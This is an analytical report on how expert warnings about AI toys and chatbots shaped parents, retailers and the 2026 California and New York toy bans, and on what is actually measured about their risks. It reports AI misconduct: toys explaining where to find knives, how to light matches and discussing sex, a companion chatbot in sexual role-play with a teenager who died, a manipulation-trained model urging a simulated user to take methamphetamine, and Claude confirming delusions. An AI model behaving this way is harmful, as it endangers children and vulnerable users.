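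Parents have responded to dangerous toys before. In 2007, American regulators recalled many toys, often because of lead paint. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that Christmas sales of the types of toys involved fell unusually sharply, and that companies with no recalls lost sales too. But these were official recalls of products with a known poison, so a campaigner's warning about a chatbot might have a smaller effect.

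### The MMR vaccine scare

The fall in vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) in Britain is a much better-measured case of experts and news coverage changing what parents did. In February 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders. Parents or doctors of eight of the children linked the onset of symptoms to the MMR vaccine. The paper stated that it had not proved a connection. But at a press conference, Wakefield recommended separate vaccines for the three diseases until the question was settled.

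In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. It had fallen by about one percentage point before the paper appeared, and the steepest falls came later. Press coverage peaked in 2002, after the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine.

A local comparison is stronger evidence than the national figures that news coverage caused the fall, though neither proves it. The *South Wales Evening Post*, a Swansea newspaper, had begun its own campaign in 1997 about the vaccine's supposed dangers. Brendan Mason and Peter Donnelly found that vaccination fell by 13.6 percentage points in the area where the paper circulated and by 2.4 points in the rest of Wales. Something else could have caused the drop there, but a difference that large is hard to explain without the newspaper.

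Dan Anderberg, Arnaud Chevalier and Jonathan Wadsworth found that vaccination fell faster among more educated parents, who had previously been the most likely to vaccinate their children. These parents may have heard the claim sooner. They also became less likely to accept other childhood vaccines that nobody had questioned.

Researchers at Cardiff University surveyed the public in 2002 and found that 53% thought the evidence for and against the vaccine must be equal because both sides got equal coverage. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence supported the vaccine.

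The scare also fits Witte's model fairly well. Autism frightened parents, and they could respond easily by skipping an appointment or paying for separate vaccines. Measles frightened them less because vaccination had made it rare. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales then rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008, and an outbreak centred on Swansea in 2012 and 2013 produced more than 1,200 reported cases and one death.

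Large studies found no link between MMR and autism. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money from lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Vaccination among English two-year-olds did not return to 92% until 2012–13.

The comparison with AI toys fails in several respects. Health authorities recommended the MMR vaccine, gave it free and recorded who received it, so parents who refused it had to depart from normal practice, and researchers could count them. A family can avoid an AI toy by simply not buying one, and nobody records that decision. Unlike refusing a toy, refusing a vaccine also exposes other people's children to infection.

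The claims also differ. Wakefield's was false, and most medical experts rejected it. PIRG's testers did get explicit replies from toys, but we don't know how often such replies harm children at home. The MMR scare shows that an expert's claim can change parents' behaviour when journalists keep repeating it, and that a correction can take many years to work. It can't show how many parents will decide not to buy an AI teddy bear.

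### The costs of being wrong

If an expert wrongly reassures parents, a child may hear something disturbing or become attached to a product that its maker later changes or withdraws. The company may also leak recordings of the child, which it can't get back. Reassured parents may supervise less, which makes them less likely to notice the expert's mistake.

Mistaken warnings can lead parents to keep children away from AI that would help them learn. In a 2022 experiment by Xu and colleagues, some children watched an ordinary broadcast of a science programme, while others watched a version in which the main character asked them questions and responded to their answers. The children who watched the interactive version did better on a test straight afterwards. WHYY's *How does AI affect child development?* describes a review in which researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia concluded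 that AI could improve learning, creativity and social interaction but could harm development without the right safeguards.

Young children probably lose little by going without AI. Zero to Three, an American early-childhood nonprofit, accepts that good AI tools can help children learn new skills, but doesn't consider them necessary and tells parents that it is fine to wait. A three-year-old can play with an ordinary teddy bear instead of a talking one. Xu's experiment tested a character that researchers had designed to teach a particular lesson, so it is weak evidence that children miss much without the toys PIRG tested. A 15-year-old who gives up a chatbot that explains algebra well could lose more.

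Alarm could also lead children to use products with less supervision. A child who can't have an AI toy might use a general chatbot on a parent's phone, and a teenager barred from one companion app might find another that doesn't check ages. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but parents have helped children get around restrictions before. In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 about Facebook, which required users to be at least 13. More than half of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account, and most of those parents had helped to create it.

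## How expert warnings feed demand for regulation

An expert's warning can lead to a law in two ways. It can worry the public, who then press their representatives for rules. It can also reach a legislator directly, often from the group that tested the product, and prompt a bill before most voters have heard of the product. Retailers can act on the same warning without waiting for public pressure or legislation.

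In the early 1980s, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues studied how an NBC investigation into fraud in home health care affected the public and policy makers. They knew about the broadcast in advance, so they randomly assigned people to watch it or another programme, and interviewed policy makers before and after it aired. Both viewers and policy makers came to see the problem as more important. But the policy changes that followed came from journalists and government staff working together, not from the shift in public opinion.

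That was one programme on one subject, but the history of AI toy laws looks similar. Documents show how campaigners passed test results to legislators, but there is much less evidence that voters asked for regulation.

### How a problem gets attention

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which problems people consider important, rather than on their opinions about those problems. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the presidential campaign. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue received, with correlations above 0.9. Editors might have been covering what voters already cared about, so Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later ran experiments in which they added stories on a chosen problem to a week of television news. People who watched the altered programmes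 then rated most of those problems as more important than they had before.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments tend to act when a problem becomes prominent, someone has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable. Often a focusing event makes the problem prominent. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters, defined this as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policy makers learn about at almost the same time.

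In 1987 a lawn dart, a heavy metal-tipped dart for garden games, killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California. Her father lobbied for a ban, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission imposed one in 1988. The commission also had estimates that lawn darts had caused thousands of emergency-room visits. Legislators who wanted to ban AI toys cited a death that involved a different product. They had no deaths and no injury count from the toys themselves, only a test in which adults had talked to them.

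### From a chatbot death to a toy bill

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. The bot played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations had become romantic and sexual. Most people first heard of him that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. The lawsuit and its coverage, rather than the death itself, were therefore the focusing event.

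California state senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243 in response to cases like this. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified for the bill at several hearings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Companies that run companion chatbots must now have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the bot is artificial, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

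On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. He said it could amount to a ban on children using such tools. SB 243 gave Padilla a legal definition of a companion chatbot and a record of expert testimony, but the governor had just rejected a broad ban.

Senator Steve Padilla's next bill, SB 867, proposed a ban for toys alone. His office's press release announcing the bill described PIRG's toy tests and then, at greater length, Setzer's death. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the Californian advocacy group that sponsored the bill, opens with SB 243 and Setzer, then turns to toys. In his statement to both legislative committees, Padilla described Setzer's death and added, "Now, this same technology is being put into toys."

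The sentence is accurate, because AI toys and Character.AI both use language models and are both promoted by their makers as companions. It is also the weakest step in the argument. A teenager who spends months in private, sexual role-play by text is in a very different situation from a four-year-old who asks a toy bear for a story. The death is some evidence that a chatbot can fail a child in distress, but we can infer little from it about how often a toy would do so, or what would happen next.

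Padilla also simplified the case when he said the bot was unable to respond with empathy. In the conversation the Assembly's staff reprinted, the bot told Setzer, in character, not to talk about killing himself. It did not direct him to anyone who could help, and it later urged him to "come home". Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

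### What legislators cited

Padilla had introduced SB 867 by 7 January 2026, when *Calif. Bill Proposes 4-Year AI Toy Ban To Mull Safety Rules* (Berg, 2026) reported on it for the legal news service Law360. PIRG had published its first tests of AI toys less than eight weeks earlier, on 13 November 2025. Public opinion could hardly have formed, reached legislators and led to a bill in that time, especially over the holidays.

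CALPIRG, the Californian partner of the toy testers at PIRG, lobbied for the bill. It told the Senate committee that each of the three toys in PIRG's research "would tell a child where to find dangerous objects", such as knives and matches, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). This claim goes further than PIRG's report, in which only the Kumma bear told testers where to look for knives.

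*SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 June, takes nearly all its facts about current AI toys from PIRG. It reprints the toy bear Kumma's instructions for lighting a match shortly after describing the bear as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those instructions came from Mistral's model, as PIRG had disclosed, so a legislator reading the analysis would have blamed the wrong company's software.

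The staff also described an experiment in which a chatbot urged a man called Pedro, who was trying to give up methamphetamine, to take some. They didn't mention that Pedro was a simulated user, or that the chatbot was not a product on sale. They also left out that the researchers were studying a risky training method, and had trained the model to win the approval of simulated users to see whether it would become manipulative.

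Most of the other expert evidence was about older children or other technology. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch relied on a commentary about adolescents and companion apps. This was somewhat relevant to a bill that then covered toys for anyone under 18, though few 17-year-olds play with talking toys. Children Now cited research on voice assistants, including a 2017 study of 26 children. It also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a general critique of language models that isn't about children. These sources support the claim that young children readily trust machines that talk, but none of them measured how an AI toy affects a child over months of use.

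By the time the bill passed, the qualifications had disappeared. Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that researchers had found "AI toys will talk in-depth about sexually explicit topics", although PIRG's detailed results had attributed such talk only to Kumma. Still, a toy on sale for children had given those answers, and legislators did not need to know how often this happened to object to it.

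The law doesn't closely match the evidence lawmakers quoted. According to the final text in *SB 867* (2026), on the legislation tracker GovBuddy, it bans toys that include a "companion chatbot", defined as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The definition doesn't include advice about matches and knives. The maker of a toy that remembers nothing between conversations could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply, even if the toy's answers are dangerous, while the ban does cover a toy that gives safe answers but remembers a child's name and worries.

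Padilla's main argument was that a pause would give the state time to write safety standards. But the law does not require anyone to write them or to study the toys. It bans their manufacture and sale until it expires on 1 January 2031. New York's bill did include a study when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), state agencies would have had four years to report on the toys' educational value, children's attachment to them, parents' use of controls and a dozen other subjects. The study may have been dropped from the Assembly version, since the New York State Senate's later summary of that version doesn't mention it and the bill has three sections instead of the original five.

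### What the order of events rules out

The Senate voted 39–0 for SB 867 in May, and the Assembly voted 74–1 for it on 31 August, according to the roll calls on LegiScan's *CA SB867*. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

Padilla proposed an age limit of 18, although Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026) gave it as 12. The final law covers toys for children under 16 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

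New York followed a few months later. Gounardes introduced his bill on 10 March, and the Senate passed it in early June. Lawmakers cited risks to children's privacy and emotional health, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 24 November. The law bans chatbot toys marketed to children aged 12 and under for five years, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and takes effect on 22 February 2027.

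The dates make it possible to reject some accounts of what caused what.

| Decision | Date | Warnings already public | Too late to have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla introduces SB 867 | Early January 2026 | PIRG's 2025 tests; chatbot lawsuits | All tests and letters of late 2026 |
| New York legislature passes its ban | June 2026 | The same, plus Common Sense Media's toy tests | All tests and letters of late 2026 |
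| Newsom signs SB 867 | 10 September 2026 | The same | All tests and letters of late 2026 |
| Walmart, Target and Macy's agree to drop a plush cat | By 17 November 2026 | PIRG's and NBC News' 2026 tests | The coalition's letter; New York's signing |
| Hochul signs New York's ban | 24 November 2026 | The same, plus the letter, sent a day earlier | Amazon's and eBay's wider removals |
| Amazon removes most AI toys for children | By 2 December 2026 | All of the above | eBay's ban |

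PIRG's 2026 report came out in November, too late to have produced the Californian law or persuaded New York's legislature, which had voted five months earlier. It may have influenced Hochul's decision to sign, or when and how she announced it. Her office's release mentioned tests by "a national consumer watchdog", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that she told parents at the signing that there are toys "that can be harmful to your children". Her press conference also served as a warning to parents, because the law could not stop anyone buying such a toy that Christmas.

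The coalition's letter went out only a day before she signed, which is very little time to change a governor's mind.

The 2025 report is a more plausible cause, because it came first and Padilla cited it, but he might have introduced the bill without it. He was already writing chatbot laws, and in his announcement he mentioned Mattel's partnership with OpenAI before he mentioned PIRG. Senator Andrew Gounardes explained his bill partly as a father. "I have three little kids," he told an audience in March, according to City & State (2026), and he thought that no teddy bear or Barbie should contain a chatbot. When his bill passed, his office appealed to a fear that people can have without expert warnings, comparing the toys to Talky Tina, a murderous doll from a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone* (*Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, 2026).

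An earlier controversy suggests that expert warnings alone aren't enough to get a product banned. In 2015 Mattel released Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded children and chose its answers from thousands of scripted lines. Fairplay, then called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, urged parents not to buy it, and security researchers found flaws in it. No American state banned talking dolls, though in 2018 California passed a law, nicknamed the "Teddy Bears and Toasters Act" by its author, that required reasonable security in connected devices. By contrast, the toys at issue in 2026 could say things nobody had scripted, and legislators had already spent two years hearing about teenagers who died after using chatbots.

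SB 867 was also one of several child-safety bills that Newsom signed that day. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a package that included limits on chatbot sessions. A legislature already working on children's use of technology may have needed little persuading to add toys.

### Why retailers removed the toys

Retailers acted faster than legislators, though at first they removed only individual toys. NBC News contacted the shops that sold the Contixo plush cat, and Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to drop it, Tangermann reported on 17 November. Amazon was still selling the cat that day. By 20 November, Amazon had also begun pulling the toys PIRG had flagged.

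Three days later, Verghese (2026), writing for Fairplay, announced the coalition's letter in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all toys with generative chatbots that under-16s were likely to use, not just individual products. It also asked them to warn previous buyers, offer refunds and reply by Christmas, and said it would share their reply with Congress and the British Parliament.

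The British campaign group Alliance 4 Children had a good example of why removing toys one at a time doesn't work. After it tested a plush bunny, Amazon took down the listing, but another seller was offering the toy there 48 hours later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which drew on the *Guardian*. Amazon then removed that listing too.

By 2 December Amazon had removed most AI toys for children from its American site, including products from Miko, Curio and Ropet, and it now requires brands to get approval first. On 4 December eBay banned such toys worldwide. Rachel Franz of Fairplay credited the more than 155 signatories with "incredible results" (Verghese, 2026, in *Breaking News*).

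The letter probably helped, but Franz's account leaves out the new laws. Amazon would soon have had to stop selling the toys in California anyway, and it said it would, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Managing a different catalogue for each state is a nuisance, so a ban in two of the largest states can be enough reason for a retailer to drop a product nationally. *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eBay's new policy prohibits toys that connect to a "companion AI chatbot", which is very close to the term in California's law.

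Neither explanation fully accounts for where the companies removed the toys. Amazon removed them in the United States and Canada but not in Britain, which is odd if the letter was the main cause, because the coalition had complained about nearly 30 toys on the British site. The state laws didn't require Amazon to act in Canada or eBay to act worldwide. Bad publicity before Christmas, legal risk and campaigners' pressure all gave the companies reason to act, and only they know how much each one mattered.

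### Objections to the bans

The Assembly committee recorded only two opponents of SB 867: the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California, a business-backed group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. It recorded no opposition from toy makers, AI companies or free-speech groups.

The retailers wanted the law to punish only shops that "knowingly" sold a banned toy, but the legislature did not add the word. Large marketplaces carry millions of listings from outside sellers, and the bunny that returned within 48 hours shows how easily they can miss one. Supporters of the law could answer that a listing for an AI toy usually advertises the AI, and that a marketplace excused for not knowing has less reason to check.

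The Civil Justice Association objected that the definition of a toy was too vague and would invite lawsuits. Lawmakers changed it from something "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children's play to a "physical product" that a company designs, markets or manufactures for that purpose. Requiring a physical product excludes apps. Including marketing prevents a maker from selling a toy to children while claiming to have intended it for adults, but it also gives lawyers a new term to dispute, because a shop's advertisement could now make a desk gadget count as a toy.

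Miko, which sells a robot for children aged 5 to 10, told Giella that it supports clear standards and was working to comply with state laws. It did not attack the bans, but it pointed out that PIRG's 2026 report had found its guardrails the most consistent of the toys tested. A drawback of banning a whole category is that the maker that did best in the tests loses its market along with the ones that did worst. Kumma improved after bad publicity, which suggests that testing can make toys safer without a ban. The coalition replies that a remote update could undo the improvement, but that is as much a reason for repeated testing as for a moratorium.

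Companies fought harder over rules for general chatbots. A New York bill restricting chatbots for minors faced significant opposition from technology and business groups, its sponsor, Alex Bores, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The Assembly still passed it unanimously, and Hochul signed a law on unsafe chatbot features in October. Neither state has banned chatbots for teenagers outright, even though the deaths that legislators cited involved chatbots, not toys. Most AI toys come from small firms, many of them abroad, and few parents own one. Banning them is therefore much easier politically than banning ChatGPT, so the severity of a law doesn't reliably show which product experts consider more dangerous.

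Free-speech advocates have a stronger legal argument than their absence from the committee's list suggests. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on psychologists' research, but the court said the studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression, not that the games caused it. There is less evidence on AI toys than there was on video games. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment also protects chatbot output.

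Supporters can reply that nobody at the company wrote the toy's sentences or chose to express them, and that the ban applies to a product's design, not an opinion. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question, and neither toy ban has taken effect yet. A federal challenge seems less likely. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the national law he wants to override those laws is meant to exempt child-safety rules.

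### What polls show about public demand

Most Americans want AI regulated. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of US adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Neither poll asked about AI toys, and someone who favours rules on data security might still oppose banning one.

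Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support regulation, such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Their data came from a 2023 national survey. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Someone may fully believe an expert's warning and still oppose a ban because they doubt that the government could write a sensible one.

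A correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation can't establish that warnings create demand for laws by raising perceived risk, because a third factor, such as distrust of technology companies, could produce both. Suppose 50 of 100 people distrust these companies. Of those 50, 40 think AI toys are very risky, and 80% want a ban. Of the other 50, only 20 think the toys are very risky, and 40% want a ban. Suppose also that, within each group, people are equally likely to want a ban whatever they think of the risk. Among the 60 people who see a high risk, 40 want a ban, or 67%. Among the remaining 40 people, 20 do, or 50%. A pollster would find a gap of 17 points even though nobody's view of the risk had affected their view of a ban.

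The causation could also run the other way, since people who already want technology companies regulated may find reports of dangerous toys easier to believe. The framing experiments avoid both problems, but they showed much smaller effects on support for regulation than on beliefs about harm.

Demand for regulation is also older than the warnings. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 82% of Americans thought AI and robots needed careful management. In 2023, Pew found that 81% favoured requiring parents' consent before a minor could open a social media account. PIRG first tested an AI toy in 2025, and its findings may have led people to extend an existing wish to protect children online to AI toys.

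Politicians can respond to such a wish before voters express it. Hochul made reining in large technology companies a central part of her 2026 re-election campaign, Bloomberg Government reported, and legislators could guess without a poll that parents would object to a toy bear that discusses sex. The near-unanimous votes fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that hardly anyone was willing to speak for the other side. To find out whether the toy warnings increased demand for a ban, pollsters would have to question people before and after the news and compare places with heavy and light coverage, as researchers did with the MMR vaccine in Wales.

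## How dangerous AI toys and chatbots are, as far as anyone has measured

Nobody has estimated how many children AI toys harm, so California and New York banned the toys without that figure. To produce an estimate, researchers would have to define a harm, count how often it happens over a stated period, know how many children were exposed, and find out how often it happens to similar children without the toy.

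Suppose that 12 of 10,000 four-year-olds who own a talking bear see a doctor about nightmares within a year, compared with 10 of 10,000 similar children without the bear. The bear might have caused two of the cases or none, since chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Even the number of children exposed is uncertain. The SSRS survey implies that about 15% of American families with young children own an AI toy. The British poll in Newswav gives 50%, but it uses a much broader definition.

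### From a test to a rate

In PIRG's tests, a stuffed panda listed ten places to find knives, which proved that the toy could give such an answer. How often it does so at home depends on how often children raise the subject and how often the toy then answers badly. A toy that gives a dangerous answer in half of all conversations about knives would do so in one conversation in 4,000 if children mentioned knives in one conversation in 2,000, but in one in 40 if they mentioned knives in one in 20.

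The seven toys PIRG picked in 2026 can't represent all the toys children own, so the number that fail doesn't give an overall failure rate either.

To estimate how often a toy fails, researchers would need a sample of conversations that matches how children really talk to it, including how long they talk. Even if researchers found no failures in 300 such conversations, the toy might still fail occasionally. A toy that fails in 1% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure (0.99^300). By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the result would therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

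If a toy has no failures in *n* test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 1%, a child who talks to the toy 200 times a year would get about two bad answers. Testers would need 30,000 conversations without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. Two testers who each repeat one script 150 times learn much less than 300 families would. The result may also no longer hold once the manufacturer updates the software. Manufacturers such as Curio could sample real conversations from the transcripts they keep.

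### Unsuitable answers

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the group's testers judged 27% of toy outputs unsuitable, while only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said a toy had said something inappropriate. The group concludes that the "actual rate is much higher" than parents report.

But the 27% is a share of outputs and the 4% is a share of parents. If 27% of outputs were unsuitable in ordinary play, a child who heard 20 outputs would have a 99.8% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable one, so nearly every parent would have something to report. Either parents are missing almost all of these outputs, the toys behave better with children than with testers, or the testers apply a stricter standard than parents do.

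All three explanations are probably partly right. A third of the parents didn't know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, and Common Sense Media found that alerts to parents arrived late and some transcripts left out words. The testers also asked questions few children would, such as which element with a two-digit atomic number is the most abundant in the Milky Way. Their examples of bad answers vary greatly in severity. A toy called Bondu, set for a six-year-old, explained the origin of "420", a slang term for cannabis. Miko 3, set for an eight-year-old who liked jumping, suggested "your roof, or a window", which could put a child in hospital.

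The parents' figure is weak too. If about 15% of the 1,004 parents surveyed owned an AI toy, 4% of those owners is about six people.

The evidence on older children and chatbots is better. According to Common Sense Media's *Inaugural Annual Study on AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, one in six children who had used a chatbot had seen inappropriate material, and only a third told a trusted adult. These figures come from ordinary use, so they are more realistic than test results. But they cover any time in the past, rely on children's own judgment of what was inappropriate, and include no comparison with what children see elsewhere online.

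Doctors don't appear to have reported any injury to a child who followed an AI toy's advice, but official injury statistics would probably miss one. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission uses hospital records to estimate that toys are involved in more than 200,000 emergency-room visits a year. A doctor treating a child burned by a match would record the match, but might never learn that an AI toy had explained how to light it.

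### Leaked recordings

Privacy failures are easier to count, because a leaked database contains a definite number of records. In 2015 a hacker obtained data on more than 6 million children from VTech, a maker of electronic learning toys. In 2017 security researchers found that CloudPets, a brand of stuffed animals that played voice messages, had exposed more than 800,000 accounts and left about 2 million recordings accessible online.

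In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found a similar failure at Bondu, whose toy, unlike those of the other two companies, uses a language model. Anyone with a Google account could log in to a company website and read more than 50,000 conversations between children and the toy. Bondu fixed the fault quickly and said it had found no sign that anyone else had gained access.

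These cases show that toy companies have repeatedly failed to protect children's data, but not what happened to the children afterwards. Researchers would struggle to link a fraud to a particular toy, because someone can misuse a stolen birth date years later without revealing where it came from.

### Learning and attachment

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the fullest observations of young children with an AI toy. Researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, at London children's centres, and then interviewed each child and a parent.

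The toy often handled conversation badly. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and cheerfully changed the subject. When another child offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. The researchers saw many such failures among few children, so misunderstandings are probably common with this toy.

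The evidence on attachment is weaker. Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, but children do that with ordinary teddy bears, and the study had no comparison group that played with one. The researchers say the children may have been using their imaginations. The eight children in the study that UW News described came to dislike their AI toys, which does not suggest dependence. Neither study followed children for long enough to see whether the toys affected their friendships or speech. Even if researchers had followed the 14 London children for a year and found no lasting harm, the true rate of lasting harm could still be about one child in five.

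Claims that the toys help children learn have the same weakness. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could improve communication skills, but this was their opinion rather than a measured gain. According to The National, PIRG's toy report cited research in which chatbots improved children's language and literacy. In one such experiment, published by Ying Xu and colleagues in 2022, 117 children aged 3 to 6 listened to a story. Those who answered questions from a smart speaker understood it better than those who only listened, and about as well as those who talked with an adult. But the researchers had scripted the questions, as in Xu's experiment with a science programme. No trial seems to have compared an AI toy that talks about anything with a book or an ordinary toy.

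### What AI companies count

AI companies can observe far more conversations than any outside researcher. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

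ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, and 0.07% is 560,000 people. The weekly figures can't simply be added up. The yearly total for suicidal planning would be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, but about 62 million if they were different people each week.

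Software counts these users, and small errors matter when the signs are so rare. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the software catches 400 of them and wrongly flags about 300 others (0.03%), it will report 700 per million, which is OpenAI's 0.07%, but three in seven of the flagged users would be false alarms. If the software missed more people than it wrongly flagged, the true share would be higher than 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that its estimates may change materially.

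Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Most people who call a suicide helpline are in distress that the helpline didn't cause. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled American adults, about 11 million of them would make such a plan in an ordinary year even if the chatbot had no effect. ChatGPT may have made some of these people worse and persuaded others to seek help, but the 0.15% figure doesn't measure either effect. To measure them, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same people before and after they start.

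OpenAI also tested how its models answer people in distress. In a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers met the company's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version. In other mental health conversations, the new model scored 92% and the previous one 27%. The company chose conversations likely to cause failures, as PIRG did with toys, so these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT answers well in ordinary use. OpenAI has since replaced the newer model too, so the results describe an older product.

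Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could damage a user's judgment. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Mild cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of distortion studied.

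One of Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company could rarely see what users did next, though it found some who said they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. Users rated potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others at the time, so complaints are a poor way to detect this problem. Anthropic's figures are counts of conversations, whereas OpenAI's are counts of users, so comparing them can't show which chatbot is safer.

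### Loneliness and dependence

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effects from problems its users already had, but the results depend heavily on what researchers compare the chatbot with.

People often feel less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that this relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over the course of a week, people felt the relief again after using the chatbot, but brief relief doesn't necessarily make someone less lonely in the long run.

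A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia found no lasting benefit from chatting with a supportive bot, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with the bot or write one sentence in a journal each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The comparison may have favoured the humans. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, the students who texted each other had first met briefly, and it is unclear whether the bot remembered earlier chats.

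*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. Its 183 participants may have been too few to detect a small effect.

The evidence is more favourable for chatbots built to improve mental health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness app reported better well-being than students who didn't get it. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers reported that symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among patients who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot. But the comparison groups got no app or had to wait for one, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting help. The Dartmouth team also monitored conversations, but nobody does this when a teenager uses a companion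 app alone.

Longer use might have different effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so people who felt lonelier that month may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but everyone used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

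*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with no AI use. Researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and 319 to give it up for one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell more, and they reported more social interactions each day, and the gap widened over time. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary AI use makes some people lonelier. But participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group may have made a special effort to see friends. The study also tested giving up AI in general, not just companion chatbots.

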